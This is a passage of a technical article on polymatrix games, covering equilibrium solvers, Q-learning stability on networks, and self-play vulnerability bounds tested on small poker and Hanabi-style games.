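The exact method, Lemke's algorithm, uses the fact that in every Nash equilibrium, an agent plays an action only if no other action would give it a higher payoff. For each action, either its probability or its shortfall from the best payoff must therefore be zero. In the parking game, driver 2 parks on R with probability 0, and R's payoff is 1/3 lower than L's. Payoffs in a polymatrix game are linear in the other agents' probabilities, so finding an equilibrium means solving linear equations while keeping at least one of these two numbers at zero for each action.

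Lemke's algorithm first adds an extra variable that makes the equations easy to satisfy. It then moves from one solution to the next by raising one variable from zero until another falls to zero, and stops when the extra variable reaches zero. The either-or rule allows only one move at each step, but the path can be exponentially long. Deligkas and colleagues had to use exact integer arithmetic because their floating-point versions began to fail on problems with about 60 variables. Their implementation also treated every missing edge as a game with zero payoffs, which adds unnecessary computation on sparse networks. For example, a ring with 25,920 payoffs became a matrix with 136,900 entries.

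The approximate method, called descent, starts from arbitrary strategies and finds the most that any agent could gain by deviating. It then uses a linear program to find a direction in which shifting all the strategies reduces this largest gain, moves some way in that direction, and repeats. The theoretical version of the method takes tiny steps, but Deligkas and colleagues tried about 200 step lengths each time and kept the best. In one set of first-price auctions, this cut the average time from 508 seconds to about 5 and also improved the approximation.

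### Easy and hard games

The test games included networks that mix coordination and zero-sum edges, with all payoffs drawn at random. The table shows how Lemke's algorithm performed on games with ten agents and about 26,000 payoffs. Each agent had 17 actions when every agent played every other agent, and 36 when they were arranged in a ring. Each run had a ten-minute limit, and the averages include runs that ran out of time.

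| Share of coordination edges | Everyone connected: average time | Ran out of time | Ring: average time | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 s | 0% | 18 s | 2% |
| 25% | 63 s | 4% | 184 s | 21% |
| 50% | 337 s | 45% | 413 s | 55% |
| 75% | 522 s | 74% | 593 s | 96% |
| 100% | 116 s | 0% | 600 s | 100% |

When every agent is connected to every other, the pattern resembles the worst-case theory, with pure competition easy and mixtures hard. The ring results are more surprising, because Lemke's algorithm failed on every pure coordination game. These failures reflect a weakness of the algorithm, since the games themselves are easy to solve. Working round the ring one agent at a time quickly finds the outcome with the highest total payoff, which in a coordination game is an equilibrium. Descent averaged less than four seconds on every type of game in the table, and on average left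 no agent able to gain more than about 0.001 by changing strategy.

A small increase in the size of a game can take Lemke's algorithm from usually succeeding to usually failing. In one set of games, ten agents formed two groups, cooperating within their own group and competing with the other. Increasing the number of actions per agent from 15 to 20 raised the share of runs that timed out from 36% to 84%.

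Two-player games with private information show the same sharp change. They become polymatrix games if each "type" of a player, such as a bidder with particular valuations, counts as a separate agent that plays every type of the opponent. In Colonel Blotto, two players divide their troops among several hills, and whoever sends more troops to a hill wins it. With three types per player, Lemke's algorithm solved every game with 8 troops but ran out of time on 91% of those with 12 troops.

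The exact solver's running time on auctions depended on the rules. With three items and two bidders with three types each, it took less than a second on average when the winner of each item paid the second-highest bid and a bundle was worth the sum of its items. It took 214 seconds when both bidders paid their bids whether or not they won. In a set of first-price auctions with five types per bidder, no run timed out when ties always went to the same bidder, but 43% did when ties were broken at random. The designer of a market for bidding programs can therefore make its equilibria easier to compute by changing a minor rule such as tie-breaking.

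Descent had the most trouble with games in which each agent picks a colour and earns a reward for every neighbour that picks the same one. On rings of 350 agents, up to 73% of runs of the more accurate version timed out, while Lemke's algorithm solved every game, in under two minutes on average. The more accurate version's worst approximation, an ε of 0.1065, also came from this family, and the quicker version averaged about 0.14 on the rings. Both values are far better than the theoretical guarantee for polynomial-time methods on polymatrix games, which *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) still gives as about 0.5.

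Random tests can miss bad cases. Deligkas and colleagues point out that a genetic algorithm, which evolves examples by trial and error, had built a two-player game on which a closely related method stops at an ε of 0.3393. Their own results show what is typical of the games they generated, but a network of real agents may not resemble any of those games. The running times also depend on the processors of the day, so how they grew with the size of the game is more informative. On Colonel Blotto games, the time for Lemke's algorithm grew roughly with the square of the game's size, while the time for descent grew in proportion to it.

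### Using a network that is almost a tree

Newer solvers use the shape of the network, which Lemke's algorithm ignores. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, published in April 2026, looks for a distribution over joint actions that minimizes what coalitions can gain, per member, by deviating together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this distribution gives probability 1/2 to each of the two outcomes in which exactly one agent cooperates. Neither agent can then gain more than 0.1 by deviating alone, and the two can't gain more than 0.1 per member by deviating together. Like a correlated equilibrium, the solution needs a mediator.

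The method works best on networks with low treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree. The treewidth is 1 for a tree and *n* − 1 for *n* agents who are all connected to one another. The method covers the network with small overlapping groups, solves each group for every choice its shared members might make, and then fits the solutions together. If the treewidth is *w* and each agent has *m* actions, the running time grows with *m*^(*w*+1), but only polynomially with the number of agents.

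The groups stay small only because payoffs are additive. In a general game, any two agents who both affect a third must be in the same group. An inspector facing 20 drivers would need a single group of 21 agents with 2²¹ = 2,097,152 joint actions. In a polymatrix game, the algorithm can instead assign the payoff from each edge to a dummy agent with no choices to make. Each dummy's payoff depends on only two agents, so the treewidth falls to 2, and no group has more than 2³ = 8 joint actions.

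The experiments used random polymatrix games, most of them with 30 agents, and considered coalitions of one or two. Additivity helped again, because two agents who are not neighbours gain nothing extra by deviating together. With 30 agents who have one neighbour each on average, only about 15 of the 435 pairs need checking. Two of the three sets of tests used games this sparse, which mostly consist of small, tree-like fragments and suit the method especially well. When standard no-regret learners played the games, coalitions could gain more by deviating from the learners' average play as the games grew. Checking agents one at a time can therefore make a group look stable when some pairs could still gain by deviating together.

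### Q-learning and the number of neighbours

A solver needs the whole game, whereas a learner can work from its own payoffs. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, studied when learners settle down on networks whose edge games need not be zero-sum. Each agent keeps a score, called a Q-value, for each of its actions. After every round it updates the score of action *i* by the rule

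new *Qᵢ* = (1 − *α*) × old *Qᵢ* + *α* × *rᵢ*,

where *rᵢ* is the average payoff of action *i* against the others' current strategies, and *α* determines how quickly old payoffs lose their influence. The agent then plays action *i* with probability proportional to exp(*Qᵢ*/*T*). The number *T* is the exploration rate. If two actions have scores of 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one 99.995% of the time when *T* is 0.1, 73% when *T* is 1 and 52% when *T* is 10.

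This is a simplified form of Q-learning, with full feedback and no changing states. If the agents' strategies settle, they reach a quantal response equilibrium, in which everyone favours better actions but sometimes plays worse ones. As *T* shrinks to zero, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

Hussain and colleagues proved that a continuous-time version of the process converges to a single equilibrium from any starting point if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

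*T* > *Kd*/2.

Here *d* is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has, and *K* measures how far the edge games are from zero-sum. Adding the two agents' payoff tables on each edge gives one matrix per edge, and *K* is the largest factor by which any of these matrices can stretch a vector. If every edge is zero-sum, the matrices contain only zeros, so *K* is zero and any amount of exploration is enough.

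The total number of agents does not appear in the condition. When one agent changes its strategy slightly, its neighbours' payoffs change, so they adjust, which changes the payoffs of their own neighbours. Exploration damps this process because a higher *T* makes each agent respond less to its payoffs. An agent with many neighbours receives many disturbances at once, so the damping has to be stronger. Distant agents affect it only through its neighbours, and the disturbance has weakened by then. A ring can therefore grow without needing more exploration, but a fully connected network needs more as it grows because each new agent is a neighbour of all the others.

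The experiments compared ring networks with fully connected ones. In the Shapley game, each agent has three actions, and the two-agent version is a classic example in which fictitious play never converges. Its *K* is 2, so for 15 agents the condition requires *T* to exceed 2 on a ring and 14 in a fully connected network. Hussain and colleagues started the agents from 35 different sets of strategies. With enough exploration the agents always settled, though they needed more of it when fully connected. As the number of agents grew, the exploration needed stayed level on a ring but rose in proportion to the number of agents in a fully connected network.

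The Sato game is rock-paper-scissors with a small payoff for ties, 0.01 for one player and −0.05 for the other. The game is therefore not quite zero-sum, which is enough to make play between two learners chaotic if they don't explore. In chaotic play, tiny differences in starting strategies grow until the agents' behavior is unpredictable. Hussain and colleagues give *K* as 0.05 for this game. Fifteen agents needed much less exploration to settle in it than in the Shapley game.

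The condition guarantees convergence but can require more exploration than necessary. It requires the same *T* in a star as in a fully connected network, because the star's central agent has just as many neighbours, yet in the simulations the threshold rose more slowly in stars. Hussain and colleagues suspect that a better condition would replace *d* with the spectral norm of the network's adjacency matrix. For 15 agents, this norm is 14 in a fully connected network but √14, or about 3.7, in a star.

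Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, ran the Sato game with 50 agents. An exploration rate of about 0.3 was enough to stabilise learning on a ring, but learners on a fully connected network needed a much higher rate. They also generated random games in which the correlation between neighbours' payoffs ranged from −1 (zero-sum) to 0 (unrelated). For each setting, they drew 50 games with 50 actions per agent and ran the learners for 75,000 rounds. The learners needed more exploration as the games moved away from zero-sum, but adding agents to a ring did not change how much they needed.

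These results qualify an earlier finding by Sanders, Farmer and Galla that chaos becomes more common as the number of agents grows. In their games, every agent affected every other, so more agents also meant more neighbours. The simulations are better at showing where stability ends than what replaces it, because Hussain and Belardinelli counted a run as non-convergent if strategies were still moving in the last 10,000 rounds, which can mean chaos, an irregular cycle or just slow convergence.

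The comparison between networks also depends on how payoffs scale. In these games, each additional neighbour adds another game at full stakes. If the stakes on each edge were instead divided by the number of neighbours, *Kd* would stay the same, and the condition would require no more exploration in a dense network than in a ring. Predicting whether a group of agents will be stable therefore requires knowing the stakes with each neighbour as well as the number of neighbours.

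The exploration that stabilizes learning also leads agents to choose worse actions. At an exploration rate of 2, an agent choosing between two actions whose payoffs differ by 1 picks the better one only 62% of the time. The agents may be predictable but far from a Nash equilibrium. The result is compatible with Toonsi and Shamma's negative theorem because the theorem covers only rules that stay at a Nash equilibrium once they reach it, and exploring agents usually settle elsewhere.

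### Pairwise approximations in games that are not additive

In all these experiments, the researchers built additive payoffs into the games. The results can show how hard typical games of this kind are to solve and when cycles or chaos begin, but they can't show whether real agents' payoffs are additive or how the same learners would behave with non-additive payoffs. Ma, Letcher and colleagues (2021), in *Polymatrix Competitive Gradient Descent*, instead trained agents in games that are not polymatrix, using a polymatrix game as an approximation at each training step.

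The usual method, simultaneous gradient descent, adjusts each agent's parameters as if the others were going to stay the same. This can make the agents circle an equilibrium or spiral away from it, as in the matching-pennies example. A better update would anticipate the others' changes. With *n* agents, a full version of that calculation includes products of up to *n* agents' changes, and solving such equations is NP-hard in general. Ma and colleagues kept only the products of two agents' changes and added a penalty for large steps. The result is a small polymatrix game about how to update, and its equilibrium gives the new parameters:

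new *θ* = *θ* − *η*(*I* + *ηH*)⁻¹*ξ*.

Here *θ* lists all the agents' parameters, *ξ* lists the slope of each agent's loss in its own parameters, and *η* is the step size. *I* is the identity matrix, and *H* records how each agent's slope changes when another agent's parameters change. The method can solve the linear equations using only products of *H* with vectors, so it never has to write out *H*, even when the agents' networks have many parameters.

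In the matching-pennies example, simultaneous updates with a step of 0.1 multiplied the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.01 in every round, whereas the new rule divides it by 1.01. With a step of 1, simultaneous updates would double the squared distance and the new rule would halve it. The new rule therefore doesn't need small steps when competition is strong, although it still needs them when shared interests are strong.

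Ma and colleagues tested the method on two four-player games. In Snake, players earn points for eating fruit, for making others crash into them and for being the last one alive. The last reward can't be written as a sum over pairs of players, because it depends on all three opponents being out. In the soccer game, each player defends one goal and can score in the other three. For each game, they trained one group of four agents with the new method and one group with each of three older methods, training each group together. They then ran matches that mixed agents from two groups. Agents trained with the new method won at more than twice the rate of the others, even when one of them faced three opponents trained with an older method.

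The third test was a simulated electricity market with six locations, in which three learning generators chose how much capacity to offer. A system operator then met demand at the lowest cost and set the prices. All the training methods reached similar profits, but the new one reached them much faster than two of the others and slightly faster than the third, even counting its extra computation in each step.

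The method could succeed in Snake and electricity markets even if they are not nearly additive. If each agent changes its parameters by about 0.01, a product of two changes is about 0.0001 and a product of three is about 0.000001, so three-way effects hardly matter within a single step. The method also recalculates *H* after every step, so the effect of one agent on another can change as third agents change. Ma and colleagues caution that the approximation might be inadequate in games with strong interactions among three or more agents. They did not compare it with the full calculation, so we can't tell from their results how much leaving out the missing terms hurts performance.

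Pairwise approximation has done less well at finding exact equilibria. Gambit, a widely used software package for game theory, includes Govindan and Wilson's method of repeated polymatrix approximation. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) tested Gambit's applicable methods on a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a toy card game, after removing actions that were never worth playing. The only method that solved it starts from random play and follows the quantal response equilibria as the randomness falls towards zero.

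## Self-play training and new opponents

Learners that converge together in a simulator may still do badly outside it, because they will meet agents they didn't train with. Self-play, the usual way to train an agent for a game, pits it against copies of itself. It has produced superhuman programs for Go, chess and poker, and a simulator can supply as many games as the training needs. But the agent learns only about the opponents its own training creates. DORA, a program that learned the board game Diplomacy by self-play, did well against its copies and poorly against agents that played like humans. Two agents trained by the same method from different random seeds can also do far worse together than either does with its own copies.

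In games with more than two players, an equilibrium strategy need not protect a player against new opponents, yet self-play has produced winning strategies for six-player poker. MacQueen and Wright looked for a property of games that could explain this. They proved that self-play protects players against new opponents if the game is close to a constant-sum polymatrix game and its equilibria are close to equilibria of each edge game.

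### What an agent loses when the others change

MacQueen and Wright call the possible loss vulnerability. Let *s* be the list of strategies that come out of training, and *S′* the set of strategies that the new opponents might use. The vulnerability of agent *i* is

*uᵢ*(*s*) − min *uᵢ*(*sᵢ*, *s′*), with the minimum over all the opponents' strategies *s′* in *S′*.

The agent keeps its trained strategy *sᵢ* and the opponents choose theirs independently. If *S′* contains every strategy, the definition covers opponents that try only to harm the agent. A smaller *S′* can represent opponents that trained in a particular way. In the parking game, vulnerability to arbitrary opponents is 1/3 for driver 1, 2/3 for driver 2, and zero for the inspector.

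An agent can also lose payoff simply because training has ended. No-regret learners approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which their actions may depend on a shared history that new opponents don't have. Suppose two agents each choose *a* or *b*. If both choose *a*, the first gets 1 and the second gets 0. If both choose *b*, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, each loses 1. Training might leave them alternating between both playing *a* and both playing *b*, for an average of 0.5 each. But each agent can keep only its own frequency of playing *a*, which is half the time. If both now choose by separate coin flips, their choices differ half the time and each averages −0.25. The first agent would do better by always playing *a*, for an average of 0.

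This can't happen in a constant-sum polymatrix game, where the separate strategies form a Nash equilibrium and give every agent the same average payoff as before. The remaining danger is that the opponents play other strategies.

### Two attackers and a relaxed defender

MacQueen and Wright's Offense-Defense game, in which every edge is zero-sum, shows how large that danger can be. Agents 1 and 2 each attack either the other or agent 0, and agent 0 either relaxes or defends. An attack on agent 0 takes β from agent 0 if it relaxes and nothing if it defends. If agent 1 attacks agent 2 while agent 2 attacks agent 0, agent 1 takes β from agent 2, and vice versa. If agents 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel out.

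Suppose that agents 1 and 2 attack each other and agent 0 relaxes. Everyone gets zero. Agent 0 would also get zero by defending, and an attacker that switched to attacking agent 0 would win β from it but lose β to the other attacker. No agent gains by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The table shows what happens to agent 0 if it still relaxes but the others change strategy anyway.

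| What agents 1 and 2 do | Agent 0 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack each other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 attacks 0, agent 2 attacks 1 | −β | 0 | β |
| Both attack 0 | −2β | β | β |

Agent 0's vulnerability is 2β. The attackers lose nothing by switching. Agent 1 gets zero before and after its switch, and agent 2 then gets β whether it switches or not. Agent 0 could have protected itself without loss by defending, which is also part of an equilibrium and always gives it zero. But as long as the others attack each other in training, relaxing also gives it zero, so agent 0 has no reason to learn to defend during self-play.

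### Looking at one edge at a time

The equilibrium in Offense-Defense is fragile because agents 1 and 2 are holding back. In the edge game between agents 0 and 1 alone, agent 1 could gain β by attacking, and only the threat from agent 2 stops it.

Subgame stability measures how much agents hold back in this way. A list of strategies is γ-subgame stable if no agent could gain more than γ in any single edge game by deviating from it. A game is (ε, γ)-subgame stable if all its ε-Nash equilibria are γ-subgame stable. MacQueen's master's thesis, *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), gives Offense-Defense as an example of a (0, β)-subgame stable game and contains further results and experiments.

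In a constant-sum polymatrix game, γ limits an agent's vulnerability. Any such game can be rewritten so that each edge has a constant sum, so we can assume that whatever agent *i* loses on an edge, its neighbour gains. The most that a new neighbour can take from *i* is therefore what the old neighbour could have gained by deviating in that edge game, which is at most γ. Payoffs add across edges, so the largest total loss is the sum of the largest losses on each edge, which is at most *d*γ for an agent with *d* neighbours.

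For agent 0 in Offense-Defense, the limit is 2β, which is exactly what it can lose. In the parking game, the inspector could gain 1/3 in the edge game with driver 1 and 2/3 in the edge game with driver 2, and these are the two drivers' vulnerabilities. Neither driver could gain anything on its edge, so the inspector's true vulnerability is zero. But γ is the largest of these gains, 2/3, so the general limit for the inspector, who has two neighbours, is 4/3.

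### When payoffs are only roughly additive

Few games are exactly polymatrix, so MacQueen and Wright allow for an error δ. A game is within δ of a constant-sum polymatrix game if some game of that kind gives every agent a payoff within δ of its real one in every outcome. They proved that if *n* agents train by no-regret self-play in such a game, then

vulnerability ≤ (*n* − 1)γ + 2δ,

provided that the nearby polymatrix game is (2*n*δ, γ)-subgame stable.

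The proof bounds an agent's loss in the nearby game, then converts that bound to the real game. At the end of training, no agent can gain in the real game by committing to a fixed action. In the nearby game, the payoff from the fixed action may be δ higher and the payoff from the agent's actual play δ lower, so the agent may gain up to 2δ. When the agents separate their strategies, one agent's possible gain can be as large as the sum of all the agents' possible gains, as in the no-regret theorem. The separate strategies are therefore a 2*n*δ-Nash equilibrium of the nearby game. By the condition on subgame stability, no agent could gain more than γ on any edge there, so new opponents can lower an agent's payoff by at most (*n* − 1)γ. In the real game, the loss may be up to 2δ larger, because the trained payoff may be δ higher than in the nearby game and the payoff against the new opponents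 δ lower.

Suppose there are six agents with payoffs between 0 and 1, δ is 0.01 and γ is 0.03. An agent trained by self-play can then lose at most 5 × 0.03 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.17 against any new opponents, even if they collude. In the nearby game, each opponent can do its worst alone, so coordination doesn't help them, and the error of δ applies to every outcome, coordinated or not.

The condition on γ is hard to meet, though, because in the example it has to hold for every 0.12-Nash equilibrium of the nearby game. Unless every deviation in that game gains very little, some of these equilibria leave an agent with exactly 0.12 to gain. That gain comes from at most five edges, so at least one edge must contribute 0.024 or more, and γ can't be lower than that. By the same argument, the whole bound can't normally be lower than 2(*n* + 1)δ, which is 0.14 for the six agents in the example. The error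 per agent therefore has to shrink as more agents train together. For 100 agents to have a bound of 0.1, δ would have to be below 0.0005.

MacQueen also proved that if each agent comes from a separate training run, none of them could gain more than the same quantity, (*n* − 1)γ + 2δ, by switching to a different strategy. If this bound is small, programs from different vendors would gain little by switching when they meet, even though they had never agreed on an equilibrium.

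### Only the strategies that training reaches

The bound above holds for every possible opponent, including ones who play absurdly. Agents trained by self-play avoid many bad actions, and a game may be closer to additive once those actions are removed. MacQueen and Wright illustrate this with a game called Bad Card. Three players each put β/2 into a pot, and a dealer, whose payoff is always zero, gives one of them a bad card and the other two good cards. If the player with the bad card folds, everyone gets their money back. If that player calls, the other two each decide whether to call or fold. Those of the two who call share the pot, and if both fold, the player with the bad card takes it.

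In MacQueen and Wright's equations, a player who calls with the bad card wins β if both others fold and loses β if at least one of them calls. The mixed second difference, starting from both others folding, is −β − (−β) − (−β) + β = 2β. This isn't zero, so Bad Card has no polymatrix form.

But a player with a good card should never fold, because calling gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a no-regret method that is standard for card games, plays such dominated actions with a probability that shrinks to zero. Once players with good cards always call, calling with the bad card always loses β, so it is dominated too. The player with the bad card then always folds, everyone gets zero, and the game is trivially additive. MacQueen and Wright mention only the first step, removing folds with a good card, but both steps are necessary. After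 the first step alone, a player's choice to call with the bad card benefits the others only if the dealer gives that player the bad card, so the others' payoffs still depend jointly on the dealer and the caller.

The restricted version of the theorem has the same formula, but δ and γ now describe only the strategies that training produces. The polymatrix game must match the real payoffs to within δ whenever strategies from different training runs meet, and γ must limit the edge gains at strategies that trained together. Since γ no longer has to cover all 2*n*δ-Nash equilibria, the lower limit of 2(*n* + 1)δ no longer applies. However, the guarantee covers only opponents trained in one of the ways considered, not a person, a saboteur or a program trained by some other method.

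### Trained strategies in small poker games

MacQueen and Wright tested the restricted version on three-player Leduc poker, which uses eight cards. Each player antes 1 and gets a private card. One round of betting follows, then a public card and a second round of betting. Players have to tell apart 25,800 situations, compared with 48 in three-player Kuhn poker, so listing the payoffs of every combination of strategies is infeasible.

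They trained 900 groups of three players by self-play with CFR+, a faster version of CFR, starting each group from slightly different random values. They then divided the groups into 30 sets of 30. In each set, any of the 30 trained strategies for a seat could meet any of those for the other two seats, which gives 27,000 match-ups. For each set, a program searched for a polymatrix game that fitted the match-ups. It started with all the edge payoffs at zero and adjusted them by gradient descent to reduce both the difference between the additive payoffs and the real ones and the amount an agent could gain on a single edge by deviating.

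On average, the search reached a δ of 0.009 and a γ of 0.004. With three players, the bound is 2γ + 2δ, or about 0.026, which is less than 3% of the ante. The researchers also measured vulnerability directly by playing the strategies in each set against one another. The bounds were 1.89 to 3.05 times the measured values (2.51 times on average), so the actual losses were about 1% of the ante.

MacQueen's thesis reports a similar experiment on three-player Kuhn poker, again with 30 sets of 30 trained groups. On average, δ was 0.0037, γ was 0.00015, and the bound was 1.40 times the measured vulnerability. δ is this small only because the strategies are restricted. Li and Huang calculate that the full game is at least 1.0 away from any constant-sum polymatrix game, so the term 2δ would be at least 2, which is the most that a player can lose in a hand.

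The trained strategies were also closer to equilibrium than any theorem guarantees. Earlier researchers had run CFR on three-player Leduc for 100 million iterations and found that a player could still gain 0.130 by deviating. In MacQueen and Wright's runs, no player could gain more than 0.013 after 1,000 iterations of CFR+, or 0.017 after 10,000 of CFR. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* cites a figure of 0.0045 for three-player Kuhn poker and notes that regret minimisation came this close without any guarantee that it would.

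The opponents in these tests did not differ much. For each set of Leduc strategies, MacQueen and Wright measured how much the probabilities of the ways a hand could play out differed between trained groups. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the largest difference within each set was between 0.21 and 0.26. The set with the most variety also had the highest vulnerability. A program trained by a different method might well expose larger losses.

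The bound also doesn't save any testing, because finding δ requires the payoffs from all 27,000 match-ups, and those payoffs are enough to calculate the vulnerability without a polymatrix game. The bound would be more useful if a polymatrix game fitted to some trained strategies also predicted the payoffs of strategies not used in the fitting.

### A game of private conventions

MacQueen and Wright then tried a toy version of Hanabi, in which they expected self-play to fail. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and have to give each other hints. In the toy version, chance deals hand A or hand B, and only player 1 sees which. Player 1 sends one of two signals, and players 2 and 3 each guess the hand. All three get 1 if both guesses are right and 0 otherwise.

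The signals have no fixed meaning, so the players have to develop a code during each training run. The researchers trained 30 groups with CFR, and the groups split between two opposite codes. When player 1 meets partners who use the opposite code, it gets 0 instead of the roughly 1 it would expect from training, so its vulnerability is about 1. The fitted polymatrix game had a δ of 0.5 and a γ close to zero, which gives a bound on vulnerability of about 1 as well.

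| Game | δ | γ | Bound | Bound divided by measured vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-player Kuhn poker | 0.0037 | 0.00015 | 0.008 | 1.40 |
| Three-player Leduc poker | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.026 | 2.51 |
| Toy Hanabi | 0.5 | about 0 | about 1 | about 1 |

γ alone can mislead. In Hanabi, γ was close to zero because the program had given every player a payoff of 0.5 in every outcome. Such a game is trivially polymatrix and nobody can gain by deviating, but it contains no information about how the players affect each other.

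A constant table of this kind may also fit the poker strategies well. If a player's payoff varies by at most *r* over all the match-ups, then assigning that player the midpoint of the range everywhere is off by at most *r*/2. With γ at zero, the bound is then *r*. In Leduc the measured losses were only about 0.01, so constant payoffs might fit nearly as well as the polymatrix games that the program found. MacQueen and Wright don't report that comparison. Their experiment shows that Leduc players trained by CFR+ do each other little harm, but it is weak evidence that this is because poker breaks down into two-player games.

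### What remains open about full poker

MacQueen and Wright conjecture that self-play works in multiplayer Texas hold'em because good players, human or trained, use only a part of the game that is close to a subgame-stable constant-sum polymatrix game. Hold'em is far too large for their method. Exact methods of finding equilibria fail on much smaller games. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) reports that one solver solved three-player Kuhn poker with the usual four cards in 1.1 seconds but could not solve the five-card version in eight hours.

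The success of Pluribus against professionals fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, because a program can win even if its opponents' effects on it aren't additive. A test would need many independently trained hold'em programs and records of how they perform in mixed groups. The Kuhn and Leduc experiments included no people, so testing the conjecture's claim about human players would also require a model of how professionals play.

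Pluribus refines its self-play strategy during the game, which could take it out of the region where the bound holds. In work from November 2026, Li and Huang measured how refinement affects the best-response gap, the most that any player could gain by deviating. Unchecked refinement raised the gap by more than a small tolerance in 80% of cases on three-player Kuhn poker and 12% on Leduc. Their safety check caught every such case.

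But a small gap doesn't imply low vulnerability. The gap measures how much a player could gain by changing its own strategy, while vulnerability measures how much it could lose when others change theirs. In the Offense-Defense equilibrium, the gap is zero, but agent 0 can still lose 2β. A refined strategy could pass Li and Huang's check and still do badly against new opponents, and their experiments give no evidence for or against the conjecture about hold'em.

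## Measured distance between known games and additive ones

The strategies that MacQueen and Wright trained for Leduc poker fit an additive game closely, but a deployed agent may meet opponents who play differently. A guarantee that holds against any opponent needs payoffs that are close to additive whatever the players do. In November 2026, Li and Huang measured how far several small games are from additive in this sense. Three-player Kuhn poker and the bidding game Goofspiel are far from additive, while games in which each pair of players settles its own bet can be exactly additive.

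### Finding the closest additive game

MacQueen and Wright (2023) give a linear program that finds the constant-sum polymatrix game closest to any given game. The unknowns are the payoffs in each edge game, a constant for each pair of players, and δ. The program minimizes δ under two constraints. For every player and every outcome, the player's edge payoffs must add up to within δ of their payoff in the given game. In each edge game, the two players' payoffs must add up to that pair's constant.

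Replacing a game with the nearest one that is easier to analyze is an older idea. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) gave formulas for the nearest potential game, in which a single function tracks every player's gains, as it does in coordination networks. A companion paper showed that learners in a nearly potential game end up near an equilibrium, at a distance that depends on how far the game is from a potential game.

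In a card game, a pure strategy is a complete plan for every card a player might hold and every sequence of bets. The payoffs in the linear program are averages over the possible deals. Three players with only 16 plans each have 4,096 outcomes, which give 24,576 inequalities. For games with too many outcomes, Li and Huang ran the program on a selection of plans. Leaving out plans removes constraints, so the result may be lower than the true δ but can't be higher.

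An edge payoff may depend only on the plans of the two players it connects. If it could depend on everything that happened in the hand, every zero-sum game would count as additive. With three players, for example, player 1 could receive from each opponent a third of the difference between player 1's final payoff and that opponent's. These two amounts always add up to player 1's payoff, but each depends on what the player outside the pair did.

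### Four payoffs from Kuhn poker

The mixed second difference gives a lower bound on δ without a linear program. Call the difference *D*. It combines four payoffs, and in any polymatrix game it is zero. If each of the four real payoffs is within δ of an additive one, *D* can be at most 4δ away from zero. Therefore

δ ≥ |*D*|/4.

In three-player Kuhn poker, each player antes 1 and gets one card from a deck of four. There is one round of betting, with at most one bet of 1. Suppose players 1 and 2 check and player 3 always bets. If both then always fold, player 3 wins their antes, which is 2. If one always calls and the other always folds, player 3 is equally likely to win 3 or lose 2, for an average of 0.5. If both always call, player 3 wins 4 a third of the time and loses 2 otherwise, for an average of 0. So *D* is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 2 = 1, and δ is at least 0.25.

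Payoffs are not additive here because player 3 can lose the pot only once. If one caller has a better card, player 3 loses nothing more when a second caller also has one.

Li and Huang found a larger discrepancy with plans that depend on the cards. The table gives player 3's average payoff when player 3 keeps to one plan and players 1 and 2 each choose between two.

| | Player 2 uses plan A | Player 2 uses plan B |
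|---|---|---|
| Player 1 uses plan A | 2 | −1.0833 |
| Player 1 uses plan B | −0.6667 | 0.25 |

When player 2 switches from plan A to plan B, player 3 loses about 3.08 if player 1 uses plan A but gains about 0.92 if player 1 uses plan B. The mixed second difference is 2 + 1.0833 + 0.6667 + 0.25 = 4, so δ is at least 1. Every additive approximation is therefore wrong somewhere by at least a quarter of the most anyone can win in a hand, which is 4. The linear program that found these four numbers used only some of the plans. The bound still holds for the whole game, but the true δ could be higher.

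Kuhn poker is zero-sum, so a constant total payoff doesn't make a game additive.

### Goofspiel

In Goofspiel, each player holds cards numbered from 1 to *K* and bids one of them for each of *K* prizes. The highest bid wins the prize, but nobody wins it if there is a tie for highest. In the version that Li and Huang measured, three players compete for prizes that come up in a known order. A player's payoff is its own score minus half the others' combined score, which makes the game zero-sum. Bids either stay hidden or become public after each round.

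| Game | δ | δ as a share of the largest payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, four cards | At least 1 | At least 25% |
| Goofspiel, three prizes, hidden bids | 2.5 | 50% |
| Goofspiel, four prizes, hidden bids | 4.625 | 51% |
| Goofspiel, three prizes, public bids | At least 3 | At least 50% |

An additive game with an error this large approximates Goofspiel poorly. With three prizes and hidden bids, payoffs range from −2.5 to 5, so assigning every player 1.25 in every outcome, regardless of the bids, would never be wrong by more than 3.75. The best additive game reduces that maximum error by only a third.

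As in poker, one opponent's action can make another's irrelevant. If one opponent has already outbid a player, that player loses nothing more when the other does too. The same pattern arises whenever several agents compete for something only one can have.

### Separate pots and shared pots

Li and Huang also studied a game they call pairwise showdown. Three players each get a card from a deck of four, then bet or check without seeing what the others do. Each pair compares cards and settles its own side pot. The higher card wins 2 if both players bet, 1 if only one bets, and nothing if neither does. The linear program, run on all 4,096 outcomes, gives a δ of exactly zero.

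This holds even though the cards are correlated. If player 3 has the highest card, players 1 and 2 can't have it, so player 3's card affects the odds in their side pot. But player 3 doesn't choose the card, so averaging over the deals gives a payoff for players 1 and 2 that depends only on their own two plans.

Adding a shared pot breaks additivity. In the pairpot games, each player independently gets a high or low card with equal probability, and a public signal shows which card counts as high. The players bet or check without seeing the others' choices. Each pair has a side pot, and the players who bet also compete for a shared pot with weight λ. If exactly one bettor has a high card, that player collects λ/2 from each of the other bettors. If two or more have high cards, nobody collects. So what player 1 wins from player 2's bet on a low card can depend on whether player 3 bet on a high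 one.

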